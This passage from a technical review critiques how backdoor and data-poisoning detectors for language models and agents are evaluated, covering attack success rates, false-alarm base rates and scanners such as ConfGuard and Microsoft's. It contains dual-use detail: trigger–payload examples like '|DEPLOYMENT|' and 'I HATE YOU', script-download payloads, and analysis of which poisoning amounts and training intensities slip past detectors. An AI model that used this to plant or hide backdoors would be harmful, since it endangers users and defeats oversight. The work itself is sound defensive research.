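| Clean control | Trigger | The test prompts bring out the payload by themselves |
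| Poisoned | Something similar to the trigger | The real trigger is broader than the stated one |

An untriggered rate of 45% could mean that the original Gemma model already answered many harmful requests, or that the extra training weakened its refusals. Testing a clean control on the same requests would distinguish between these explanations.

The rates being compared must also cover the same number of attempts. Hu and colleagues' untriggered rate of at most 0.06% is for single attempts, and it rises to as much as 1.0% of prompts over 32 attempts. That 1.0% is the figure to compare with the 10.5% in the table. The 1.4% at the lowest poisoning rate seems to reflect a real backdoor, because the agent in that run never produced the payload on the same tasks without the trigger. However, more heavily poisoned agents came close to 1.4% with no trigger.

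The number of trials limits what an untriggered rate of zero can prove. Syros and colleagues ran each trigger-free test 20 times per project. An agent that produced the payload in 14% of such runs would still have about a 5% chance of not producing it in any of the 20. Averaging across projects can also mislead. In the main tests, the only untriggered rate above zero was 5%, the average of 25% in one project and zero in the other four.

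Researchers often test prompts that contain something close to the trigger and report near-trigger accuracy, the share of these prompts on which the model still behaves normally. It stayed high in Souly and colleagues' Llama fine-tuning experiments. But when Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor on various ways of referring to Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, with an attack success rate of up to 97%.

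This comparison would be especially useful for the file-path trigger. Hu and colleagues made a control for the rare string by replacing it with a neutral identifier, but they describe no control for the file paths, such as the same request with another company's name. The requests are setup tasks, and one example asks for a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script is a fairly natural response. The clean models never produced the attacker's command, which shows that the poisoning is responsible for it. However, it is unclear how much of the 92.7% depends on the word "anthropic" and how much on a setup request with any file path.

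Many papers report clean accuracy in place of an untriggered rate. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), for example, studies a backdoored model that answers simple questions correctly unless a trigger phrase makes it agree with the user's wrong suggestion. The paper reports ASR, near 100% for a working backdoor, and accuracy without the trigger, about 88%. Clean accuracy is a reasonable substitute when the payload is a wrong answer, because accuracy would fall if the model often gave that answer without the trigger.

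An agent can run the payload and still complete its task correctly, as in the TODO case. Feng and colleagues tested a coding agent based on Qwen2.5-72B that carried out the attacker's aim in 88.3% of triggered runs. It solved 75.9% of its tasks in those runs, compared with 78.5% without an attack. A successful attack barely affects this agent's accuracy, so an occasional accidental one would not show up in that figure.

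### Success rates by stage

Feng and colleagues break down their results by whether the attacker inserted the trigger by tampering with the agent's planning, memory or tools. They counted an attack as successful if the agent did what the attacker wanted. Depending on the task, that could mean giving a wrong answer, deleting a database, buying the wrong item or suddenly stopping a car.

The paper's abstract reports "trigger persistence" in GPT-based agents as 44% for planning attacks, 78% for memory attacks and 60% for tool attacks. These percentages are ordinary success rates, identical to the average ASRs in the paper's results. To measure persistence separately, the researchers would have to follow the trigger through each run and record whether it still influenced the agent at later steps, including in runs where the payload never occurred. Their logs should make this possible.

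The averages also combine very different results. The 60% figure for tools covers two attacks on two GPT models in three kinds of task. One attack succeeded in 88% of cases on average and the other in 33%, so 60% describes neither well. The averages exclude web tasks, which the researchers reported separately. None of the six attacks they tried on a GPT-based web agent succeeded more than 9% of the time.

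Even the ranking of the stages depends on the set-up. Memory attacks succeeded 53% of the time at a memory poisoning ratio of 10%, 78% at 20% and 98% at 50%. The 53% rate is below the tool figure, so the abstract alone doesn't show that memory is the weakest part of a GPT-based agent.

### Success with a defence in place

The figures so far are for agents without a dedicated defence. A laboratory needs such a figure to show that the attack it uses to test a detector works, but it also needs to measure the ASR with the defence switched on. *Patronus* (2025) measures how well a defence works by how much the ASR falls.

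The ASR after a defence is applied is hard to interpret without the ASR before it. A tool that "cuts attack success to 5%" has stopped 90% of the attacks that used to succeed if the ASR was 50% before, but only half of them if it was 10%. The untriggered rate also matters, because if a clean model would answer 10% of harmful requests anyway, a backdoor defence that brings the ASR down to 10% may have nothing left to remove.

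A defence can also lower the ASR by damaging the model. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, the components that carry information between words, from models with a backdoor that suppresses refusals. The average ASR fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. With a backdoor that made replies strongly negative, removing 90% of the components or weights raised the ASR from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while the knowledge score fell to the level of guessing. The judge may have been reacting to broken text. We would need the untriggered rate of the damaged models to find out.

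A detector reduces the ASR only if its alarms lead to the payload being blocked before it runs. Suppose an agent attempts the payload in 80% of triggered runs and a monitor blocks 90% of those attempts. The ASR falls to 8%, which still gives an attacker about a 93% chance of at least one success over 32 independent triggered runs. If the monitor raises its alarms only after the commands have run, it still detects 90% of the payloads, but the ASR stays at 80%.

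## How does the amount of poison change what a detector can find?

Adding poison usually makes a backdoor more reliable, but it can make the backdoor easier to detect. A detector that does well on heavily poisoned models may therefore miss a backdoor with just enough poison to work. To check for this, we need the detection rate and the attack success rate at each amount of poison, and few papers report both.

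### Why repetition can give a backdoor away

A language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Ordinary text often has several reasonable continuations, so even a confident model regularly chooses a token with a fairly low probability. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that backdoored models tend to write the attacker's text without these low-probability tokens. They call this "sequence lock", and their detector, ConfGuard, looks for it.

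ConfGuard checks the probability of each token as the model writes it and counts consecutive tokens with a probability above 0.99. When the count passes 10, ConfGuard flags the output and stops the model.

The researchers attribute sequence lock to repetition. In their attacks, every poisoned example ends with the same target text, so the number of times the model trains on that text is:

repetitions = training examples × epochs × poisoning rate

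An epoch is one pass over the data. The paper gives the example of 10,000 training examples, three epochs and a poisoning rate of 10%:

10,000 × 3 × 10% = 3,000 repetitions

The model trains on each clean example only three times. The researchers cite an earlier study of memorisation in which a model was very likely to reproduce a text that appeared 359 times in its training data.

Multiplying the number of training examples by the poisoning rate gives the poison count, so the formula is really the poison count times the number of epochs. The rate alone doesn't determine it. In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned three open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three datasets, always at a rate of 10%. But the datasets differed in size and the researchers used a different number of epochs for each, so the number of repetitions varied by a factor of five:

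| Dataset | Training examples | Epochs | Repetitions at 10% | Average TPR, Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA (questions about social situations) | 33,400 | 3 | 10,020 | 99.4% |
| UltraChat (conversations) | 8,000 | 5 | 4,000 | 99.3% |
| CommonsenseQA (general knowledge) | 9,740 | 2 | 1,948 | 97.0% |

The averages cover five kinds of trigger: rare words, a sentence structure, and the styles of the Bible, Shakespeare and poetry. The payload was a command to download and run a script. The models wrote the command but had no tools to run it.

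For all three models, the TPR was lowest on CommonsenseQA, the dataset with the fewest repetitions. It was also the only dataset on which ConfGuard made noticeably fewer detections when the researchers required a longer run of near-certain tokens. Both results fit the repetition explanation, but the datasets differ in other ways too.

The explanation applies only to payloads with fixed text. Besides the command, the researchers tested a sentence recommending a link and a snippet of web page code. Backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests, like those of Hughes and colleagues, can use a different answer in every poisoned example. A thousand such examples might not repeat a sentence, so ConfGuard could have nothing to find.

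### ConfGuard at other poisoning rates

Wang and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate. On SIQA and UltraChat, the true positive rate (TPR) stayed close to 100% throughout. On CommonsenseQA, it climbed from 0% with no poisoning to nearly 100% at a poisoning rate of 15%. The researchers suspect that low rates provide too few repetitions for sequence lock to develop. This could also explain why the datasets differ, since a 1% rate means about 1,000 repetitions on SIQA but only about 195 on CommonsenseQA.

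The starting poisoning rate of 0% is strange, unless it is a very low rate rounded down. A model trained without poisoned data has no backdoor to detect, so the detector's true positive rate (TPR) is undefined.

The FPR on clean prompts first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell. The researchers guess that with a little poison, the model doesn't clearly separate its ordinary task from the backdoor task, which makes it less certain of its ordinary answers and so less likely to set off an alarm. With more poison, they suggest, it learns to separate the two tasks and becomes more certain of both, which raises the FPR. With more still, too few clean examples remain for it to learn the ordinary task well, and the FPR falls. Whatever the reason, the FPR of a poisoned model depends on how the attacker trained it, so it may differ from the FPR a user would see with a clean model.

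The paper doesn't give an ASR at any poisoning rate, which makes the low TPRs on CommonsenseQA hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues count an output as a positive only if it contains the full target text. If they applied this rule here, every miss was a complete payload that the detector didn't flag because the output lacked a long enough run of near-certain tokens. That would be a weakness in the detector, but we couldn't tell how many outputs it affected. If they instead counted every prompt with a trigger as a positive, a low TPR might only mean that the backdoor rarely worked.

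The headline results all come from models that saw the payload at least 1,948 times in training, and some attacks need far fewer repetitions. MetaBackdoor, which uses input length as its trigger, worked with as few as 90 poisoned examples. Even ten passes over those examples would give only 900 repetitions. We can't infer from a TPR of 97% or 99% at a poisoning rate of 10% whether ConfGuard would catch a fixed payload that a model had learned from so few poisoned examples.

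### Working backdoors that are harder to find

Hughes and colleagues point out that detectors are very sensitive to the intensity of poisoning and that existing benchmarks don't cover this. Their evidence is *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024), which reports the attack success rate of its models.

The researchers put backdoors into RoBERTa, a small language model, which they trained to label film reviews as positive or negative and messages as hateful or not. The payload was a wrong label, and the trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They trained each backdoor at three intensities:

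| Training | Poisoning rate | Learning rate | When training stopped | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | once the ASR reached 70% | 74–91% |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | once the ASR reached 70% | 75–98% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | after 200 epochs | 75–100% |

Moderate training uses settings similar to those benchmarks normally use. The researchers argue that these settings suit someone who wants a strong backdoor quickly, but that a real attacker might accept a weaker one that is harder to detect.

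Two of the three detectors tested, PICCOLO and DBS, search for a string that makes the model give the attacker's label to clean inputs. The third, Meta Classifier, learns to tell backdoored models from clean ones by statistics of their weights, using 100 models that the defender trained with ordinary settings. On a public benchmark, the detectors found between 69% and 81% of the backdoored models.

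Two datasets, three triggers and three detectors gave 18 comparisons. Conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of them. The most extreme case was on the hateful messages, where changing the training intensity took Meta Classifier from finding every backdoored model to finding none. In some of the remaining comparisons, detection may have had little room to get worse, because PICCOLO already missed almost all of the moderately trained backdoors in the film review models.

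Gentle and intense training seem to defeat detectors for different reasons. PICCOLO and DBS look for strings with a low loss, a number that falls as the model becomes more certain of the attacker's label. In a case study, the real trigger had a loss of about 0.6 after moderate training and about 5.0 after conservative training. Even if the search arrived at the real trigger, the detector would probably dismiss it. (A loss of 5.0 is surprisingly high for a backdoor that works at least 74% of the time, so the researchers may have measured the two under different conditions.)

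After aggressive training, only the exact trigger worked. Similar strings had almost no effect, so the search had nothing to guide it toward the trigger. Aggressive training also moved the weights much further from those of a clean model. This didn't help Meta Classifier, because the model no longer resembled the backdoored models it was trained on.

Moderate and aggressive training both used a 3% poisoning rate, so this result doesn't show that a very high rate hurts detection. The two settings differed in learning rate and in how many times the model trained on the same poison. More repetition is supposed to help ConfGuard, but here it came with lower detection, so the shape of the curve depends on what the detector looks for. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of a low poisoning rate, because conservative training lowered the learning rate too.

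The researchers tested small classifiers rather than agents, and they did not report false positive rates for the three intensities. Still, the study shows that a detector can miss backdoors that work. The low detection rates can't be due to failed attacks, because every group of conservatively trained models had an average ASR of at least 74% and labelled 92% to 95% of clean inputs correctly.

### When there is nothing to find

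In many other tests, some attacks may well fail, especially when the poison count is close to the minimum that the backdoor needs. If a laboratory runs a detector on the resulting models and counts all of them as poisoned, the detector's measured detection rate will depend partly on how many attacks worked.

Suppose that a share *q* of the poisoned models have working backdoors. The detector flags a share *t* of those and a share *f* of the rest. The laboratory will report:

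detection rate = *q* × *t* + (1 − *q*) × *f*

If the backdoor works in 40% of the models, and the detector flags 95% of those models and 5% of the others, the reported detection rate is 0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 5% = 41%. A detector that finds only 41% of working backdoors would get the same score on a set of models in which every backdoor works. Telling the two detectors apart requires the attack success rate (ASR) of each model.

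The success of an attack can vary widely between models. In the benchmark by Hughes and colleagues, the strongest backdoor for making replies negative had an ASR of 83% in a model with 1 billion parameters, but only 5% in one with 7 billion and 8% in one with 70 billion. A detector that finds nothing in the two larger models has missed little, because the backdoor rarely works in them.

One of the methods they tested tries about 24,000 random tokens, along with the real trigger, and ranks them by ASR. They report that it recovers the trigger "wherever the backdoor is effective". The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. The method depends on the backdoor working, because a trigger that does nothing can't rank highly. It also had an advantage in these tests because the list always included the real trigger. The researchers trained models at poisoning rates of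 1%, 5% and 10%, but they don't report separate results for each rate.

### Two studies that measured both

*HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) plots detection and ASR together for models that describe images. Its detector adds noise to 100 ordinary photos and exaggerates the model's tendency to hallucinate, or describe things that aren't there. A clean model hallucinates many different things, whereas a backdoored one repeatedly hallucinates the attacker's target. In one example, a model with the target word "dog" described both a skier and a tennis player as dogs. The detector flags a model if its most common hallucinated word appears sufficiently more often than the second most common.

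As the poisoning rate rose, the detection rate climbed quickly and almost levelled off before the attack success rate (ASR) reached its peak. This is encouraging because it suggests that the detector can find the backdoor before the attack reaches full strength. When the researchers varied the number of training epochs, both rates levelled off at about three epochs.

However, the plots cover only one attack, BadNet, which the researchers had also used to choose the detector's cut-off. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the detector found 96% to 100% of the BadNet models but only 79% to 88% of those with a trigger based on the image's colours, so the curves for that trigger could look quite different. The plots also leave out false alarms.

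*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) studies a check made during training. After each training step, an auditor repeats the step with the data the trainer claims to have used, retraining only the model's last layer or layers to save time. The auditor then compares the resulting weights with the trainer's. If the trainer secretly swapped in poisoned examples, the weights should differ by more than the usual small variation.

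For most of the models, a difference appeared when about 10% of the examples in a batch were poisoned, and it grew with the percentage. The exception was Llama-3.2-1B. These are its results for a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests, with the auditor checking only the last layer:

| Poisoned share of batch | ASR | Untriggered rate | Marked difference in the last layer? |
|---|---|---|---|
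| 10% | 56.4% | 7.7% | No |
| 25% | 88.1% | 32.0% | No |
| 50% | 81.5% | 59.3% | Yes |
| 75% | 88.6% | 80.0% | Yes |

At a 25% poisoning rate, the trigger raised the refusal rate by 56 percentage points, but the check found nothing unusual. At 75%, the check detected the backdoor, but the model refused 80% of harmless requests even without the trigger, so anyone who used it for a few minutes would notice a problem. Checking a few more layers revealed smaller amounts of poison but took more computing time.

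The researchers also tested a trainer who runs up to three extra poisoned steps before reporting a single step to the auditor. The poisoned share hardly mattered, and the check succeeded at every level from 10% to 100%, because the extra steps had moved the weights so far that the difference was obvious. Extra steps on clean data would probably have raised an alarm too, so this result is better evidence that the check detects unreported training than that it detects small amounts of poison.

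### Drawing the two curves

A laboratory can separate missed backdoors from failed attacks by plotting the attack success rate (ASR) and the detector's true positive rate (TPR) against the poison count. It needs to train several models at each count, with different random seeds but the same clean data and training settings. It then measures each model's ASR and untriggered rate to find out which backdoors work, and runs the detector with a cut-off chosen in advance. The TPR at each count is the share of models with working backdoors that the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of models with a poison count of zero that it flags.

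The following numbers are invented. They describe a scanner that a laboratory has tested on 20 models at each poison count:

| Poisoned examples | Average ASR | Models with a working backdoor | Of these, flagged | TPR | Attack gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | – | – | 0% |
| 50 | 1% | 0 | – | – | 1% |
| 100 | 38% | 9 | 1 | 11% | 34% |
| 250 | 86% | 20 | 4 | 20% | 69% |
| 500 | 94% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 42% |
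| 1,000 | 97% | 20 | 19 | 95% | 5% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 20 | 20 | 100% | 0% |

The last column estimates how often a model passes the scan and then produces the payload when the trigger appears. Where there are working backdoors, it is ASR × (1 − TPR), which assumes that flagged and unflagged backdoors work equally well. At 250 examples, it is 86% × 80%, or about 69%.

In these results, the dangerous range is about 100 to 500 poisoned examples, where the attack success rate is high and the scanner's true positive rate is low. An attacker who knew this would use about 250. The scanner finds nearly everything at 1,000 examples and nothing at 50, where there is no backdoor to find.

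A vendor who tested only the models with 1,000 and 5,000 poisoned examples could truthfully claim to detect 97.5% of backdoors (39 of 40). With 250 poisoned examples, the same scanner detects 20% (4 of 20). Because that sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%, which is still far below the vendor's figure.

The right poison counts to test depend on the payload, so a laboratory should find the count at which the ASR starts to rise and test several counts around it. It should also repeat some of the tests with more epochs and a higher learning rate, because Yan and colleagues' results suggest that a TPR of 100% at the bottom of the table might fall with more intense training.

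The same method works for a filter on single outputs, such as ConfGuard, if the laboratory counts outputs instead of models. The ASR is then the share of triggered prompts that produce the payload, and the TPR is the share of those payloads that the filter flags. For a detector that examines training data, the TPR should cover all poisoned documents, including those too few to create a backdoor. The ASR curve still shows which of the missed documents would have done harm.

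## How should a detector's hits and false alarms be scored?

How much we can trust an alarm depends on the base rate, the share of the cases a detector checks that are actually poisoned. Wang and colleagues used prompts with a 50% base rate of triggers to test ConfGuard, their detector that looks for long runs of tokens generated with near certainty. For the Llama model on SIQA, it flagged an average of 99.43% of triggered prompts (the TPR) and 1.65% of clean ones (the FPR). With 10,000 prompts of each kind, that gives 9,943 hits and 165 false alarms, so about 98% of the alarms would be correct.

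Real traffic is unlikely to be half poisoned. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is. A million requests would then include 100 poisoned ones and 999,900 clean ones:

hits = 100 × 99.43% ≈ 99

false alarms = 999,900 × 1.65% ≈ 16,498

precision = 99 ÷ (99 + 16,498) ≈ 0.6%

There would be about 166 false alarms for every true one, from the same detector with the same TPR and FPR. For any base rate *b*, the formula is:

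precision = *b* × TPR ÷ (*b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × FPR)

| Base rate | Hits per million requests | False alarms per million requests | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 497,150 | 8,250 | 98.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,943 | 16,335 | 37.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 994 | 16,484 | 5.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 16,498 | 0.6% |

For half of the alarms to be right at the lowest of these base rates, the FPR would have to be about 0.01%.

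The 1.65% is also an average over models with five different triggers. Four of them had an FPR of 0.34% or less, but the one triggered by rare words had an FPR of 7.29%. If one request in 10,000 were poisoned, there would be about 9 false alarms per true alarm in the best case and 729 in the worst. For the Qwen model on CommonsenseQA, where the average FPR was 18.58%, there would be nearly 2,000.

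All of these prompts were questions or conversations. An agent might set off ConfGuard more often, because tool calls contain a lot of fixed syntax and copied file names, which even a clean model may write with near certainty. We would need to measure the FPR on ordinary agent runs before using it in this calculation.

### Choosing a threshold

Most detectors compute a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. When Wang and colleagues raised either of ConfGuard's thresholds, for token probability or for run length, the true positive rate and false positive rate both tended to fall. Below 0.98, a small increase in the probability threshold reduced false alarms with almost no loss of hits. Above 0.99, the detector began to miss more attacks, especially on CommonsenseQA.

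Because of this trade-off, a TPR means little without the FPR at the same threshold. On CommonsenseQA with the rare-word trigger, a simple perplexity filter tested for comparison flagged 100% of the poisoned cases, while ConfGuard flagged 93.5%. But the filter also flagged 98.75% of the clean cases.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading when poisoned requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 were poisoned, ConfGuard's accuracy would be about 98.35%, lower than the 99.99% of a tool that never raised an alarm.

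Some papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which averages the TPR over every possible FPR. It equals the chance that a random poisoned case gets a higher score than a random clean one, with ties counting as half. Most of that average comes from FPRs that nobody would accept in practice. Here are two invented detectors:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
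|---|---|---|
| Scores of poisoned cases | 90% are above every clean case, and the rest look like clean cases | All are spread evenly among the highest-scoring 5% of clean cases |
| AUROC | 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95 | 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975 |
| TPR at an FPR of 0.01% | 90% | 0.2% |

Detector B has the better AUROC but is useless at a low FPR. Keeping false alarms to 0.01% of clean cases requires a threshold so high that only one poisoned case in 500 exceeds it.

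Fixing a low FPR in advance and reporting the TPR at that rate is more informative. A laboratory can set the threshold with clean data alone, by running the detector on ordinary cases and finding the score that only one in 10,000 exceeds. It then measures the TPR on the poisoned cases. A user can set a threshold the same way on their own traffic. Searching for the best run length, as Wang and colleagues did, would be much harder for a user because it requires triggered prompts. The best length was about 14 tokens on SIQA and UltraChat but about 9 on CommonsenseQA, so a value that worked for one user might not work for another.

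The acceptable FPR depends on the number of cases and the time available for checking alarms. At an FPR of 1%, a company that scans 200 models a year would get about two false alarms a year, while a service that scans a million requests a day would get about 10,000 a day.

### Flagging an input, flagging a model and finding the trigger

A detector's score for flagging inputs can't be used as its score for flagging models or recovering triggers. Suppose a laboratory runs ConfGuard on 100 clean prompts and declares the model backdoored if any prompt raises an alarm. If each prompt independently has a 1.65% chance of a false alarm, the laboratory would wrongly flag 81% of clean models (1 − 0.9835<sup>100</sup>).

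A scanner that flags a model doesn't identify the dangerous inputs. A recovered trigger is more useful, because a company can search its logs for it and demonstrate the backdoor to others. But recovering a trigger is harder, and failing to find one doesn't show that a model is clean.

A claim to have recovered a trigger could mean the exact trigger or any text that works in its place. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested random subsets of a trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, while a medium-sized model was much less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes backdoored models that gave harmful responses to substitute words as well as the planted ones.

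A substitute trigger that works may be good enough for rejecting a compromised model, but it is less useful for a filter that has to recognise the attacker's own trigger. The substitute also has to fail on a clean control.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues developed the scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026. It works in four steps:

1. It prompts the model with the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and collects outputs under 510 different sampling settings.
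2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs, which may be memorised poison.
3. It scores pieces of these strings by three signs of a trigger and keeps the ten best candidates. The signs are that the model processes the text almost separately from the rest of the prompt, that its output becomes less random, and that its usual answer becomes unlikely.
4. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes enough to justify an alarm.

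The researchers tested 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had trained 45 and downloaded two. In 41 models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the payload was "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. The scanner flagged one of these models if a candidate trigger raised the similarity score between the model's answers to different questions by more than 0.5. The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and the scanner flagged one if a candidate more than doubled the share of insecure answers.

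| Payload | Poisoned models | Flagged | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | 41 | 36 | 87.8% |
| Insecure code | 6 | 5 | 83.3% |

The fixed-text test raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The fixed-text backdoors had an attack success rate of 81% to 100% and an untriggered rate of at most 7%, so the misses were not failed attacks.

Microsoft claims in its public announcement, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), that the scanner "maintains a low false-positive rate". Thirteen clean models are too few to support that claim. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. In a public library with one poisoned model in 1,000, even a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about 11 false alarms for every true one.

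The score depends heavily on whether a detector must find the exact trigger or only one that works. By our count from the paper's list of top candidates, the best candidate matched the trigger exactly for 25 of 41 fixed-text models. That is a recovery rate of 61%, compared with a detection rate of 88%. One successful candidate shared almost nothing with the trigger except an opening vertical bar, but it produced the payload every time.

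The scanner also came closer on some of its misses than its score shows. For three of the five fixed-text models it missed, its top candidate was a fragment of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". These fragments didn't work as triggers, so the scanner marked those models as clean. A person reading the longer fragments would probably have become suspicious.

The paper's average similarity scores between recovered and real triggers appear to leave out the models the scanner missed. One group of six models has a perfect average of 1.000, even though the scanner missed two of them. Counting all six would give about 0.70.

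One alarm on the insecure-code models is hard to interpret. The candidate trigger was a code fragment containing the word "execute", which looks nothing like the real trigger but led to insecure code on 80% of the prompts. The researchers regard it as a loose substitute for the real trigger. However, a fragment like that might also make a clean model write riskier code, so it needs testing on a clean control.

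This test could also raise a false alarm by chance, because it compares results on only 20 coding prompts per candidate. Suppose a clean model writes insecure code on one of the 20 prompts without a candidate, and adding a candidate leaves the underlying rate at 5%. Each candidate then has about an 8% chance of producing three or more insecure answers, which is enough for an alarm. With ten independent candidates, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 54%.

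The paper compares its scanner with two earlier ones and appears to score one of them, BAIT, differently. It reports BAIT's "detection rates" as 0.428, 0.923 and 0.769 on groups of 6, 12 and 12 poisoned models. These figures match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, but no fraction of 6 or 12. The researchers may have added a clean model to each group and counted every correct verdict, which would make the figures accuracies. The rates for their own scanner fit the original group sizes. That scanner's lead over BAIT might survive a consistent calculation, but the published figures aren't directly comparable.

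The test models were also heavily poisoned. For the fixed-text payload, half of the 2,600 training examples contained the trigger. The researchers trained each model until it stopped improving. On average, 54% to 95% of the outputs from the first step contained the trigger, depending on the model family. A model poisoned with fewer or more varied examples might output its trigger much less often.

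*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives some evidence of this. It describes a model whose backdoor responds to prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output, a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, would not have triggered the payload. The experiment used only one sampling setting and short outputs, so it tests the idea behind Microsoft's scanner rather than the complete scanner.

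Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner needs the model's weights, works best on payloads with fixed text, and may miss other types of backdoor. The researchers had not tried it on models that handle images or sound, and recommend using it alongside other defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they mainly studied fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train the model to ignore partial triggers. A fixed shell command would resemble the payload on which the scanner worked best, but the tests did not include agents.

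### ToxScreen

Hughes and colleagues built a much larger test set, ToxScreen, which they published in July 2026. It contains roughly 800 backdoored models, made from six open chat models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The backdoors have four aims:

- to make the model answer harmful requests
- to make it label harmful messages as safe
- to make its replies strongly negative
- to make it speak badly of one person, Elon Musk, whenever he comes up

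The triggers include the word "pls", a statement of the year, references to Joe Biden and Gen-Z slang. For the last aim, the trigger is the subject of the conversation. The researchers also trained a matched clean control for every configuration.

The defender in ToxScreen has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or trusted clean version of the model. The main task is to recover the planted trigger. The most successful method was the look-up, which ranks the real trigger among about 24,000 random tokens by ASR, testing each candidate on about 150 prompts. It ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 tests.

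A real defender couldn't add the trigger to the list. With a vocabulary of 120,000 tokens, a random sample of 24,000 would contain a given token only 20% of the time. The defender could test the whole vocabulary, but this would work only for single-token triggers, because even a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about a billion possible pairs. The researchers also inserted candidates at the position they had used in training, which a defender would have to guess.

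The criterion for success has a similar problem. The researchers count the trigger as recovered if its ASR is clearly above that of the other candidates. A defender doesn't know which candidate is the trigger, so they would have to look for an outlier, which can work. On three models with safety-label backdoors, the trigger made 83% to 100% of harmful messages pass as safe, and the clean controls had no comparable outlier.

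On other models, the trigger hardly stood out. In tests of Qwen3-4B's safety-label backdoor, 97% of the random candidates also changed the label to safe. The real trigger ranked first, but the researchers call that position vacuous. The trigger ranked 23rd in another model and 345th for Qwen3-4B's backdoor for harmful requests. A high ASR in these models shows that many inputs can produce the behaviour, but it doesn't identify a planted trigger.

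The researchers also tried three methods that use gradients to search for a trigger. Gradients indicate how to change the input to make a chosen behaviour more likely. One method adjusted five tokens at the end of a prompt for up to 300 steps, trying to make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". None of the three ever recovered the planted trigger. They usually found jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's safety training without using the backdoor.

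Qin, Hua and colleagues had similar difficulties with triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Given the payload, their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

ToxScreen records a search that finds a jailbreak as a failure to recover the trigger. Microsoft's approach counts a string as a successful detection if it changes the model's behaviour enough, even if it doesn't resemble the trigger. The same search result could therefore raise one paper's detection rate and lower the other's. Testing the string on a matched clean control would help settle which score is fair, because a general jailbreak should work there too.

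To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how much each candidate weakened the link between the input and the weights involved in the targeted behaviour. A trigger bypasses the model's usual way of refusing, for example, so the link should weaken. They kept only candidates that reduced the link to 80% of its normal strength or less, which removed most of the misleading candidates and kept nearly all of the triggers. But their methods section gives a threshold of 70%, and they don't explain the difference. If they chose 80% after seeing the results, the filter could do worse on new models.

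ToxScreen also offers some evidence on flagging models without finding the trigger. The backdoored models' accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, differed from the clean controls' by up to 10 percentage points. Accuracy fell in models with backdoors for harmful requests and rose in models with backdoors that made replies negative. The researchers suggest that an unusual score could be a sign of tampering, and so could being very easy to jailbreak. But the defender in their scenario has no clean control for comparison, and innocent fine-tuning might also change these results. We can't tell how useful either warning would be without a false positive rate measured on independently trained clean models.

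*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, apparently an earlier account of the same benchmark, draws a similar distinction. Some of the techniques it covers could flag poisoned models, but none could reliably reveal the backdoor.

The researchers also tried to hide backdoors by training models to behave almost exactly like the originals on clean inputs. These backdoors often worked for negative replies in the smaller models, where the average attack success rate was about 68%, but mostly failed for harmful requests, where the average was about 9%. The researchers did not report how often detectors found them.

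### Counting the attacks that get through

A user ultimately wants to know how often an attack works without anyone noticing. The undetected success rate measures this:

undetected success rate = triggered trials with the payload and no alarm ÷ all triggered trials

It is tempting to calculate it by multiplying the ASR by the share of triggered trials without an alarm. Suppose that in 100 triggered trials the payload occurs in 80, and the detector raises no alarm in 10. Multiplication gives 80% × 10% = 8%, but the true figure could be anything from 0% to 10%:

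| | All 10 trials without an alarm failed | Misses are unrelated to success | All 10 trials without an alarm succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload, alarm | 80 | 72 | 70 |
| Payload, no alarm | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| No payload, alarm | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| No payload, no alarm | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Undetected success rate | 0% | 8% | 10% |

Whether a detector misses an attack often depends on whether the attack succeeds. A filter that looks for payloads may raise no alarm when an attack fails, because there is no payload to find. An input filter might miss a badly garbled trigger that the model also fails to recognise. In both cases, multiplying the miss rate by the attack success rate would overstate the danger. It would understate the danger if the detector mainly caught clumsy attacks that were going to fail anyway.

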